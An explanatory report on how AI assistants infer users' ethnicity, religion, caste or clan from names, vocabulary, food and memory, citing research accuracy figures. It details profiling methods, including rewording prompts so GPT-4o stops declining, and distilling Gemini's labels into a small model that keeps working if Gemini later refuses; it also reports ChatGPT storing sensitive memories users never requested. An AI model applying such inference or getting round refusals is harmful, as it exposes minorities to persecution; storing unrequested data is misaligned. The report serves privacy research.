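# When a Language Model's Inferences About One User Expose a Whole Community

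## What an assistant learns about a user, and how that can concern a group

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn patterns of language from very large collections of text. These patterns make attribute inference possible, which means working out a fact about a person that the person did not state. The fact may be an age, a home town, or membership of an ascriptive group, one that people usually enter by birth or that others assign to them, such as an ethnicity, a religious community, a caste or a clan. Group membership concerns more people than the user. Someone who gathers such inferences about many users may gain the ability to tell who belongs to a group or where its members live, which is called group exposure.

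In an invented conversation, a man who works in a warehouse asks an assistant to write a polite message to his manager. He wants to swap some shifts next month so that he is home by sunset, and he cannot work on Fridays between half past twelve and two. He then asks for a marshmallow recipe without gelatine for a party in his daughter's class. Finally, he asks how long a cream cake will keep in warm weather, because he has to carry it from the bakery behind the bus depot to his brother's flat two streets away. The assistant answers all three requests, and neither of them mentions religion.

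A reader who knows a little about Islam will have guessed the family's religion. The main communal prayer of the week falls around midday on Friday, Muslims who fast during Ramadan eat at sunset, and gelatine often comes from pigs. Each of these details is a cue, meaning that it is more common among members of one group than among others. Each also has other possible explanations, since vegetarians avoid gelatine too and many people have a regular appointment on Fridays. Together, though, the cues suggest that the family is Muslim, and the bakery gives a rough idea of where they live. The guess also covers the brother, who has never written to the assistant.

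### What the assistant has before it

The current conversation may be only a small part of what an assistant uses to learn about a user. Many assistants also have persistent memory, which consists of notes about a user that the assistant keeps and reuses in later conversations. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Users don't have to ask for any of this. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many conversations to build up a picture of the user. Its sample summary covers work, hobbies, travel and "community involvement".

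Users can read and correct such a summary, but OpenAI warns that it may leave things out and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. Memory matters here because weak cues accumulate. A year of small questions about food, holidays and family visits is much better evidence about a user than one question about gelatine, even if the user has forgotten most of them.

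Connected accounts add material that the user did not write. An inbox may hold a wedding invitation, a newsletter from a place of worship or a receipt for a religious donation, along with the names of relatives. Since August 2026, some subscribers have been able to set up tasks that start when a new email or a message on the workplace chat service Slack arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports on a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies and civil society together on privacy and free expression. The technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy pointed out there that users may not know how much these tools can access, and that AI companies may retain information inferred about users as well as what users typed.

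OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) states that the company does not process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about users. This commitment concerns only the purpose of the processing. A note that someone is never free at Friday lunchtime and avoids gelatine may serve only to improve scheduling and recipes, but an informed reader could still infer from it that the person is probably Muslim.

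### Who else may see the results

A recipient is anyone other than the user who sees what the assistant writes or stores. In the invented conversation, the obvious recipient is the manager. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary recipients like this, who draw conclusions from what they read without setting traps or asking leading questions. In one of its examples, an assistant arranges a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The person handling the booking can infer that the user has diabetes, even though the request never uses the word.

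Inferential leakage occurs when an assistant's output lets a reader infer a sensitive fact without naming it. Direct disclosure occurs when the output names the fact. If an assistant tells a manager that a warehouse worker needs new shifts "as a Muslim", it discloses his religion directly. If it writes that he must be home by sunset all next month and is never free at Friday lunchtime, it lets the manager infer his religion. A message that lists only the shifts he would like to swap makes his religion much harder to infer.

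The company that runs the assistant also receives the information, and some of its suppliers may too. OpenAI lists cloud hosts, customer service firms and safety services among the vendors to which it discloses personal data. If a user has an account through an employer, the account's administrators may be able to read the chats. The warehouse worker may therefore have shown his employer the whole conversation, including the part about marshmallows, when he meant to send one message. If a business builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's models, the agreement between the two companies governs the content instead of OpenAI's public privacy policy.

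Authorities can also obtain user data. OpenAI (2026) requires US agencies to produce a warrant or equivalent before it hands over the content of chats, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. It generally notifies the user beforehand unless the law forbids it. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests for the following six months. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the count nearly doubled in half a year. Parties to civil lawsuits can also seek user data, through a separate procedure (OpenAI, 2026).

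Abdalla describes how police can run a reverse search, starting from a prompt and asking who typed it. Such a search might expose a community, whereas a request about one suspect's account does not. In the US case Abdalla discusses, investigators used prompts to find a single ChatGPT user in a child-safety investigation, and Abdalla considers that request properly limited. But if an agency asked for everyone in a district who had wanted to know what time the fast ends, it would get a list of people mostly from one religious community. OpenAI's current policy is that agencies should identify the accounts they want unambiguously, which a request this broad could hardly do. Other companies and governments may have different rules.

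### Memorisation, disclosure and inference

Discussions of privacy often run together three ways in which a private fact can end up in an assistant's output.

A language model may have memorised personal information from its training data, and it can reproduce passages of that data. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) identifies birthdays, email addresses and home addresses as especially prone to leak from today's models. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) describe an early case in which the Korean chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data.

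The user may also have stated the information directly. If the warehouse worker had written "I'm fasting for Ramadan", the assistant could have copied those words into the message to his manager. This would involve no guesswork, and the only problem would be sharing the words with his manager.

In attribute inference, a model can work out a fact about a person that has not been stated anywhere. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". The commuter did not mean to reveal a location, but GPT-4, then a leading model, correctly named Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Staab and colleagues observe that inference can work on any text given to the model, whereas memorisation threatens only people whose data was used in training. Inference sometimes needs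 very little text. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) includes a prompt for predicting a person's most likely religion from a name and a state.

Leaks and correct inferences need different remedies. Weidinger and colleagues note that the two may feel the same to the person affected, although they have different causes. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing personal records from the training data, or by training with differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much any single record can influence the model. Neither step would help the warehouse worker, because the inference requires only general knowledge about Friday prayers, Ramadan and gelatine, not a record of him. A model without that knowledge would be of little use to Muslims who ask for help openly. To prevent the harm, developers have to control which inferences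 an assistant draws or uses, and in which applications.

Researchers have given this problem comparatively little attention. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection of chats. The remaining 8% or so covered attribute inference, leaks through AI agents and the piecing together of scattered public facts.

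"Direct disclosure" describes what an output contains, regardless of how the assistant got the information. An assistant that writes "as a Muslim" to the manager makes a direct disclosure whether the user said they were Muslim or the model guessed it.

### Ethnicity, religion, caste and clan

An ethnicity is a group whose members share, or are thought by others to share, a common ancestry, and usually also a language, customs or a homeland. A religious community is a group with a common faith and practice, and a sect is a branch within one, such as Sunni or Shia Islam. Membership does not always depend on belief, since neighbours may still regard someone who stopped praying years ago as a Catholic or a Muslim. In Lebanon, sect is also a legal and political matter, because the constitution divides parliamentary seats among religious communities. A clan is a group of people who trace their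 descent to a common ancestor, most often through the father's line. In Somalia, where most people share a language and a religion, clan may be the division that matters most in a conflict, and a system that watched only for ethnicity and religion would miss it.

Caste is a hereditary and traditionally ranked division of society, found mainly in South Asia. In India a person is born into a *jati*, one of thousands of communities that the state groups into broader official categories. The Scheduled Castes are communities that suffered untouchability, the practice of shunning people as polluting. The Scheduled Tribes are communities that the state recognises as tribal, many of them historically isolated from the rest of society. Other Backward Class is the official term for a large and varied set of other communities that the state considers socially and educationally disadvantaged. Everyone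 else falls into the general category.

These labels carry legal benefits. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) explains that some parliamentary constituencies are open only to candidates from a designated caste or tribal category. Records of caste therefore exist for reasons unrelated to persecution, and land records in the state of Bihar give the owner's *jati*. How much a name reveals depends on the region. Some surnames in Bihar, such as Paswan, are well-known markers of a Scheduled Caste, whereas the names of village council heads in Rajasthan do not consistently indicate caste.

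Membership usually passes from parents to children, so a correct guess about the warehouse worker is probably also correct about his brother and his daughter. The exposure is also hard to undo, because people can't change their ancestry the way a bank can replace a leaked card number. People do convert, but in some places that is dangerous, and others may still treat a convert as a member of the old community. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether this gives the group itself a claim to privacy, beyond the claims of its members.

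### Declining, holding back and the norms of a setting

An assistant can protect such facts through refusal or abstention. Refusal means openly declining a request. If the manager pasted in the worker's messages and asked what religion he was, the assistant could say that it will not guess. Abstention means not drawing, stating or using an inference, whether or not anyone asked for it, as in the plain message about shifts. Over-refusal means declining a harmless or useful request, such as one for a gelatine-free recipe, because it touches on religion. An assistant that often did this to protect the minority would serve its members worse than everyone else.

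Many researchers use contextual integrity, a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to judge when information should pass from one person to another. The theory holds that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a flow with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the attribute and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. When the warehouse worker's message discloses his religion, the assistant is the sender, the manager is the recipient, the worker is the subject and religion is the attribute. The transmission principle is that he supplied the details to get his shifts changed. The same sentence would be unobjectionable if the recipient were his brother.

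### An invented town

To count how many people an inference reaches, suppose that the warehouse worker lives in a town of 100,000. A minority of 2,000 people, including his family, all live in one neighbourhood of 5,000. Members make up 2% of the town and 40% of the neighbourhood.

Suppose someone labels every resident of the neighbourhood as a member. Recall, the share of members who are correctly labelled, is 100% because all 2,000 members live there. The false positive rate, the share of non-members who are wrongly labelled as members, is about 3%, or 3,000 of the town's 98,000 non-members. Precision, the share of people labelled as members who are members, is 40%, or 2,000 of 5,000.

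Even with a false positive rate of 3%, three out of five labels are wrong because non-members greatly outnumber members. These errors don't make the rule safe, because anyone who wanted to harm the minority would find every member on the list, and the 3,000 neighbours wrongly listed could suffer the same treatment.

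## How a model infers ethnicity, religion, caste or clan from text

A list of everyone in one neighbourhood selects people by address alone. A language model can combine an address with a name, a recipe and a turn of phrase, and nobody has to specify beforehand which of these details matter.

### Kinds of cue

Names are often the strongest cue. Parents tend to choose names that are customary in their community, and surnames pass down through families. An assistant may get a user's name from their account, an email signature or a pasted CV.

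Vocabulary can also reveal a person's group. Bengali speakers from Hindu families usually call water *jol*, while those from Muslim families usually call it *pani*. A mother's sister is typically *mashi* to a Hindu and *khala* to a Muslim, so a request for a birthday message to one's *khala* hints at the writer's religion in a way the writer would hardly notice. Researchers don't seem to have measured how much kinship terms reveal by themselves. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a paper on assistants with persistent memory, uses a language model to judge what a careful reader could infer from a message. Its instructions to that model list workplace jargon and phrasing typical of a region or first language as possible evidence.

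Food, festivals and prayer are more direct evidence of religion. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, asked a model to infer the religion of Indian internet users. Their prompt lists temple opening times, vegetarian recipes for fasting and local Diwali events as examples of evidence that someone is Hindu. The users' YouTube searches included *namaz ka tarika*, which asks how to perform the Muslim prayer, and the name of a Hindu hymn. When the evidence was less explicit, the model could still use the choice between Urdu and Hindi script, or between Pakistani and Indian television dramas.

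The dates of a user's questions become more revealing over time. One question about eating before dawn might come from a runner or a shift worker. But Ramadan starts about eleven days earlier each year, and if the questions shift with it the following year, the Islamic calendar explains them much better than a training plan does. An assistant with persistent memory could have a record of both years.

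Places work as cues when members of a group live close together or gather at particular shops, schools and shrines. Occupation reveals most about caste, which historically tied families to particular kinds of work. In India, leatherwork and the cleaning of sewers and latrines have long fallen to Dalits, as many members of the Scheduled Castes call themselves, so these jobs reveal much more about caste than a job in software does.

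### How training teaches the association

During training, a language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a passage. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. An Indian newspaper might introduce the politician Ram Vilas Paswan as a Dalit leader. If many articles mention Dalits near the surname Paswan, these adjustments make "Dalit" a likelier word wherever the surname appears, without a programmer writing a rule to connect them. Recipe sites and forum posts can lead the model to link foods and fasts to religions in the same way.

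Noah Dasanaike, a doctoral student in government at Harvard, gives this explanation in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* and uses it to make predictions. If models learn the association from ordinary text, they should do well on first names and rare surnames, which official name tables leave out, and badly where different groups use the same names. Labelled examples should add little, because the model has already learned the association. This last prediction held for the best model in the main tests, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Its accuracy on Florida voters fell slightly with ten labelled examples in the prompt, from 80.7% to 79.3%.

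A model doesn't need to have been trained on a particular name to infer something from it. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, trained much simpler programs to infer religion from the letter sequences in South Asian names. The programs could classify names that were absent from their training data, and the letter patterns they relied on reflected the names' languages of origin.

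Dasanaike tested whether the models had memorised voter records, which state each person's race, and got results that memorisation can't explain. The models kept their accuracy on people who registered to vote after training had ended and on artificial names that appear in no voter file. They also kept their advantage over the older method in Alabama and South Carolina, whose voter files have never been posted publicly.

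### Bayes' rule for one resident

How far a cue should move a guess depends on how common the group is to begin with. In the invented town, 2% of residents belong to the minority. Suppose that a resident shows a cue found in 85% of members and 3% of other people. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the resident is a member by comparing the two ways in which someone could come to show the cue:

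(0.02 × 0.85) ÷ (0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.017 ÷ 0.0464 ≈ 37%

The cue fits the group very well, and yet the resident is probably not a member, because non-members outnumber members by 49 to 1.

Further cues are easier to add using odds. A 2% chance of membership is odds of 1 to 49. The first cue is about 28.3 times as common among members as among others (0.85 ÷ 0.03), so it raises the odds to 28.3 to 49, which is again 37%. A second, independent cue that is ten times as common among members multiplies the odds by ten, to 283 to 49. Together, the two ordinary details raise the probability of membership from 2% to about 85%.

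This calculation holds only if the cues are independent within each group, meaning that showing one cue doesn't make the other more or less likely among members or among non-members. Suppose the cues are avoiding gelatine and avoiding lard. A vegetarian from outside the minority avoids both for the same reason, so the second cue is weaker evidence of membership than it seems. If, among people who avoid gelatine, members are only twice as likely as non-members to avoid lard, the probability rises from 37% to 54% instead of 85%. If everyone who avoids gelatine also avoids lard, it stays at 37%.

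Location causes the same problem. A resident of the neighbourhood where the minority lives has a 40% chance of being a member before any other cue appears. Treating the first cue as independent of location raises that to 95%, which is far too high because neighbours share shops and habits. If 15% of the neighbourhood's non-members show the cue because they use the same butcher and bakery, the correct probability is 79%.

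A language model does not carry out this sum, and its confidence may differ widely from its accuracy. Dasanaike compared the probabilities GPT-4o gave its answers about Florida voters with how often those answers were right. The model was overconfident, with an average gap of 16 percentage points. Counting overlapping cues twice can cause overconfidence, but Dasanaike did not test whether it did so here.

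### The older method, from surnames and places

Researchers in the United States have long used Bayes' rule to infer race when records don't include it. One method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and where they live. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), it multiplies the probability of each race given the surname by the share of that race's population living in the person's area, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The surname figures come from the US census, which publishes only names that occur at least 100 times.

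BISG depends on the same independence assumption as the calculation for the town. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) illustrates it with the surname Smith: among White people, being called Smith should not change the probability of living in a particular place. The assumption can fail for broad categories. "Asian", for example, covers people of Chinese and of Indian descent, who have different surnames and may live in different suburbs. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, try to correct for this by adding voter-file data on which surnames occur where.

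In North Carolina, Dasanaike found that BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and more than 65% in the richest. BISG relies heavily on the district, so it classifies a Black resident with a common surname in a mostly White, wealthy district as White. Language models, which put less weight on place, roughly halved this effect in three of the four states that Dasanaike later examined, but not in Florida.

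### Dasanaike's tests on names

Dasanaike's January 2026 paper, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested whether a language model could do the job of BISG without name tables, including outside the United States. A typical prompt gives a person's name and location and asks the model to classify their race or ethnicity by returning only one category from a list. The six models were Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, and three models with downloadable weights: DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-4.7 and the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash.

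For the US test, Dasanaike sampled 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. Each sample had equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. The Lebanese sample had 3,500 voters, 500 from each of seven sects, from a file that records everyone's sect and is not available online. The Indian samples were 130 members of parliament from seats reserved for Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, 300 people from Bihar's land records, and 300 elected village heads from Rajasthan. The last two samples each had equal numbers from the four official caste categories.

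| Share classified correctly (%) | Florida | North Carolina | Lebanon, 7 sects | Indian MPs, 2 categories | Bihar, 4 categories | Rajasthan, 4 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 99.2 | 74.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 80.5 | 54.5 | 91.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.5 | 74.1 | 44.8 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 44.5 | 65.4 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
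| GLM-4.7 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 47.7 | 86.9 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62.3 | 72.3 | 31.2 | 73.8 | – | – |
| BISG | 68.2 | 68.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 14 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The models' lead over BISG in the United States is smaller than it looks, because the models were given full names and BISG only surnames. When Dasanaike added first and middle names to BISG in October, its score in Florida rose from 68.2% to 78.0%, compared with 83.8% for Gemini. In the same paper, Dasanaike also tested 35 models in four states, each at its lowest reasoning setting. Thirty beat ordinary BISG in all four states, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the improved version in all four. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in every state.

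The test's equal-sized groups are also unrealistic. BISG is about 85% accurate on Florida's actual voters, according to *STRATA* (2025), because many of them are White and it classifies White voters well. In the balanced sample, it identified only 48.8% of Black voters, while Gemini identified 81.7%. For someone worried about exposure, this recall for minorities matters more than overall accuracy. By Bayes' rule, precision would be lower where the minority is small.

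Removing first names lowered Gemini's accuracy in Florida by nearly eight percentage points, while removing the county lowered it by only one. Adding other details about the person helped little. In a subsample of 300 Florida voters, party registration raised accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7%, a difference of six people. When the prompt included age, gender, party, city and postal code together, accuracy was no higher than with name and county alone. One likely reason is that a first name already gives some information about a person's age and gender.

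The wording of the prompt strongly affected some models. Dasanaike found that when the prompt contained only a voter's name and location, GPT-4o declined or gave an answer outside the expected categories for 1,842 of 2,000 voters. With the standard prompt, which states the task and lists the permitted answers, it gave a usable answer for every voter.

The near-perfect score for Indian MPs may overstate what a model can infer from names. The model had only two options, and a program that always answered "Scheduled Caste" would have been right 64% of the time, about as often as DeepSeek. MPs are also public figures, and news reports and encyclopedias often mention that they hold a reserved seat, so Gemini may have recognised some of them instead of interpreting their names. The results for land records and village heads are a better guide to what a model could infer about an ordinary person.

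### Why Bihar names reveal caste and Rajasthan names often don't

Gemini identified 97.3% of the Scheduled Caste landowners in Bihar but only 48.0% of the Scheduled Caste village heads in Rajasthan. In Bihar, surnames such as Paswan, Chamar and Dusadh are also the names of castes. If a model's training data includes text about Bihar's politics, such names will appear in it next to the word "Dalit" many times.

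Names follow different rules elsewhere in India. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026), which infers caste from politicians' names, explains that some states favour hereditary surnames, while in others a name may include a village, the father's name or a clan, in varying positions. The study therefore has five language models vote on which part of each name is the surname, then looks it up in a database that links surnames to *jatis*. A father's given name or a village name reveals much less about caste than a surname like Paswan, which may be why Gemini did so much worse in Rajasthan.

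The pattern was reversed for Scheduled Tribes, with Gemini identifying 72.0% of them in Rajasthan and 58.7% in Bihar. Dasanaike does not explain this, but the surname Meena probably helped, since it is common in Rajasthan and is also the name of one of the state's largest tribes. The risk to people who want to keep their caste private therefore varies within a state too, and in Rajasthan a Meena may be easy to identify while a Dalit neighbour is not.

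The overall results in October were similar, at 75.3% for Bihar and 57.7% for Rajasthan. Figures for some single categories moved by eight or nine points, but each category had only 75 people, so differences of that size shouldn't carry much weight.

### Groups that names tend to miss

Gemini's accuracy in Lebanon also depended on how distinctive a group's names were. It correctly identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names differ from those of other Lebanese, and 86.4% of Shia voters, many of whom have names such as Hussein and Ali. It identified only 55.2% of voters from the Druze, a small religious community that grew out of Shia Islam. Accuracy was even lower for the two Greek Christian sects, whose members often have names that other Christians also use.

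Many Druze are therefore hard to identify from their names alone, but someone who also knows their home village may make a much better guess. In the October paper, Dasanaike built a version of BISG for Lebanon from the voter file. It did best on the Druze and the Greek Catholics, who live in particular districts, while the language models did best on groups with distinctive names. Druze names also contain more information than most models use. Gemini found more than half of the Druze, whereas DeepSeek found 5.6% and GLM-4.7-Flash almost none.

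Dasanaike took samples of about 500 people from the electoral rolls of India, Uganda, Nepal, Armenia, Chile and Costa Rica, had the models classify each person, and compared the totals with official figures. Gemini classified 80.2% of the Indian sample as Hindu and 13.9% as Muslim, close to the census figures of 79.8% and 14.2%. But it classified only 0.2% as Buddhist, compared with 0.7% in the census. Many Indian Buddhists come from Dalit families that converted in the 1950s or later and kept their surnames, which may explain the shortfall.

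Indigenous people make up 2.4% of Costa Rica's population in the census, but the models' estimates ranged from zero to 0.2%. Most have Spanish names like their neighbours, so their names give a model little evidence of their ethnicity. In Chile, Gemini estimated the Mapuche, the largest indigenous people, at 4.0% instead of 9.9%. When a name fits several groups, the models tend to choose the largest one. In Uganda, for example, Gemini estimated that the Baganda, the largest ethnic group, made up 24.7% of voters, against 16.5% in the census.

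A small group can still show up in a model's estimates. Armenia's Yezidis, a religious and ethnic minority, are 1.2% of the population, and Gemini estimated 1.0%. The other four models in this comparison found almost no Yezidis. But in a sample of 500, 1.0% is only five people. A correct total also doesn't prove the model picked the right individuals, since people wrongly included can cancel out people wrongly left out.

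### Small models trained on a large model's labels

Classifying millions of names with a commercial model costs money and leaves a record with the company that runs it. Dasanaike showed how to avoid both by training Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, on 1,200 Florida names labelled by Gemini. Training raised its accuracy from 7.3% to 75.7%, compared with 83.3% for Gemini on the same test. A slightly larger version, Qwen3-1.7B, reached 79.7%.

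The task was harder in Lebanon, where the best of the small models reached 65.0% accuracy with 800 labelled names, about ten points below Gemini, and the smallest reached 52.0%. Dasanaike reports that training the small models on people's recorded groups instead of Gemini's labels changed their accuracy by only about two points on average, and sometimes lowered it. The 1,200 labels cost a few cents. Small models already trained on Gemini's labels would keep working even if Google later made Gemini refuse such requests.

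### From names to ordinary writing

People who chat with an assistant reveal themselves through much more than their names, but only 5.8% of the privacy papers that Mireshghallah and Li surveyed were about inferring personal attributes from indirect evidence. Much of that work predates today's language models and studies older techniques.

Research on what large language models can infer from ordinary posts began with a 2023 study by Staab and colleagues. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours reading them and recording what they could tell about eight attributes, such as age, income, location and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine language models, which could guess each attribute up to three times. GPT-4's first guess matched the human readers' answer 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time.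 The models had only the text, while the human readers could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from. The researchers estimate that the models did the work about 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost.

After a commercial tool had deleted places, names, dates and similar details, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%. The text still contained regional slang and mentions of local habits. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steered friendly conversations towards private facts, and it worked out the location, age or sex of the simulated users 59% of the time.

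None of the eight attributes was ethnicity or religion. Place of birth comes closest, and GPT-4 got that right in 92.7% of cases, although the sample was small. The accuracy figures cover only facts that the human readers had already found, so they don't measure how often a model could learn something about a random Reddit user.

Later studies moved from posts to conversations. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were better than human annotators at inferring users' attributes from artificial past dialogues. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) simulated people seeking emotional support from a chatbot. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one model play each person while another played the chatbot. They told the first model to keep personal information private unless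 the conversation gave it a reason to share. GPT-5.4, run separately, then tried to infer 21 attributes from each transcript.

The model guessed about nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so a single conversation of around a dozen user messages exposed about a third of the profile. That share rises to about 41% if an attribute counts as exposed when any of three guesses is right. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones.

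Again, neither ethnicity nor religion was among the attributes. The artificial conversations may also understate leaks of this kind. Wang and colleagues compared them with real counselling sessions and found that the simulated users talked more about symptoms and less about everyday life. Age could be inferred from 88% of the real sessions but only 47% of the artificial ones. Remarks about family, upbringing and routine are the sort that would also reveal a person's religion or caste.

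### Religion, caste and clan in conversation

The evidence on caste and sect therefore comes mostly from names and very little from conversations. Dasanaike's 97% for Scheduled Caste landowners in Bihar measures what a model can do with a name and a district, not how well it would identify a Dalit user who never gives a surname but writes about work, food and a home village.

The study by Zaman and Garimella appears to be the only test of inferring religion from real conversations with an assistant. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 212 people in India, removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, religion or ethnicity, and asked Llama 3.3 to infer each person's religion from the rest. The model scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, averaged across religions and weighted by their size.

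That score may mean very little. If 80% of the participants were Hindu, roughly the share in India as a whole, a program that answered "Hindu" every time would also score 0.71. Zaman and Garimella give no such baseline for religion, so we can't tell from this score whether ChatGPT conversations reveal it. The same model scored 0.83 on the participants' YouTube searches, which is harder to attribute to guessing the majority religion. People search YouTube for prayers and hymns, while their chats with an assistant are more often about work or study.

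The researchers also asked the participants about caste but did not test whether the model could infer it, because they feared the test would help legitimise caste profiling. They plan a separate study with more safeguards. Their choice is understandable, but it leaves the risk to Dalit users of AI assistants unmeasured.

In their larger sample, of 1,057 people in four countries, Llama correctly named the country of 95% of the Indian users but only 53% of the Pakistani ones. It often placed users in the United States or Britain based on their fluent English and technical skill. If the same pattern holds for religion and caste, a model in conversation will most easily identify members of a group whose writing matches what it associates with the group, and it will overlook a member who is an engineer and writes polished English.

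There appears to be no published test of how accurately models infer clan, even for Somalia, where clan matters so much. Somali names usually consist of a person's own name followed by the father's and the grandfather's, so they seldom state the clan directly. But many clans have home districts, and Maay, a variety of speech common in parts of the south, is particularly associated with the Digil and Mirifle clans. A model could combine such cues with what it has read about prominent families to guess a user's clan.

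## How assistants store the inference, act on it and pass it on

A model can guess a user's clan or religion while answering, without stating the guess. The guess usually disappears when the conversation ends, unless the assistant has saved it or the details behind it. Even if nothing is saved, the guess can change what the assistant recommends and reach other people through messages the assistant drafts.

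### What ChatGPT wrote down about 80 users

European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States. The users exercised this right to obtain their chat histories and donated them for research. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, and the researchers traced each one to the message that triggered it.

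Users asked ChatGPT to remember something in only 84 of those messages, about 4%. It created the other 96% of the entries unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few with unusual wording. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar automatic share, 95.4% of 7,051 memory updates.

Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare the entries with definitions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. About 28% of the entries contained personal data, such as a name. About 7% contained data from the law's special categories, which include health, ethnic origin and religious belief. Most of these entries concerned health. More than half of the participants had at least one special-category entry.

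According to its documentation, OpenAI has trained ChatGPT not to proactively remember sensitive information unless the user asks. Yet even if all 84 requested entries were sensitive, about 60 special-category entries would have been stored without a request. This number is rough because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100 entries.

Most entries stayed close to what users had said. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, for example, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. GPT-4o, again acting as judge, rated 77% of the entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported.

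ChatGPT therefore seems to have stored few guesses about these users. But the 7% figure covers only entries that are sensitive by themselves, so it would probably exclude a note about the warehouse worker's Friday lunchtimes, which suggests his religion only when combined with other details.

ChatGPT's memory has changed since Dash and colleagues collected their data. They studied saved memories, separate notes that ChatGPT added one at a time. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI extended memory to past conversations in April 2025, using the background process called dreaming, and built the 2026 version on it. The 96% figure means little for a system that keeps revising a summary on its own.

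In one experiment, Dash and colleagues taught open-weight models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, then had them write notes on all the messages, not just the ones ChatGPT had selected. The share of notes with sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. A system that draws on more of a user's conversations may therefore store more notes with sensitive information, although ChatGPT's current system may select its material differently.

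An assistant with more reliable memory is also more likely to retain cues to a user's community. OpenAI gives a vegetarian diet as an example of a preference that ChatGPT should remember and respect. In India, vegetarianism is more common among Jains and upper-caste Hindus than among Dalits or Muslims, so a saved note that an Indian user is vegetarian is also evidence of the user's religion and caste. OpenAI may keep a log of a saved memory for up to 30 days after the user deletes it.

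### How a cue becomes a stated fact

Memory also affects what users later say. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (October 2026) measured this with 300 simulated users, each based on one respondent to a US census survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users through 80 separate sessions of everyday requests, while one of four other models played the assistant and summarised each session afterwards. The assistant could read its earlier summaries during the conversation in only half of the runs, but the summaries accumulated in all of them.

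After every fifth session, the assistant's model read all the summaries and tried to infer 24 attributes of the user, including race, Hispanic origin, place of birth and citizenship, but not religion. After 80 sessions, the four models on average inferred 59.3% of the attributes correctly if the assistant had used its memory and 53.3% if it had not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred 66.3% and 58.5% correctly from the same summaries. The summaries therefore revealed most of this information even when the assistant had not used its memory. But the gap grew with the number of sessions, and 80 is not many for someone who uses an assistant every day.

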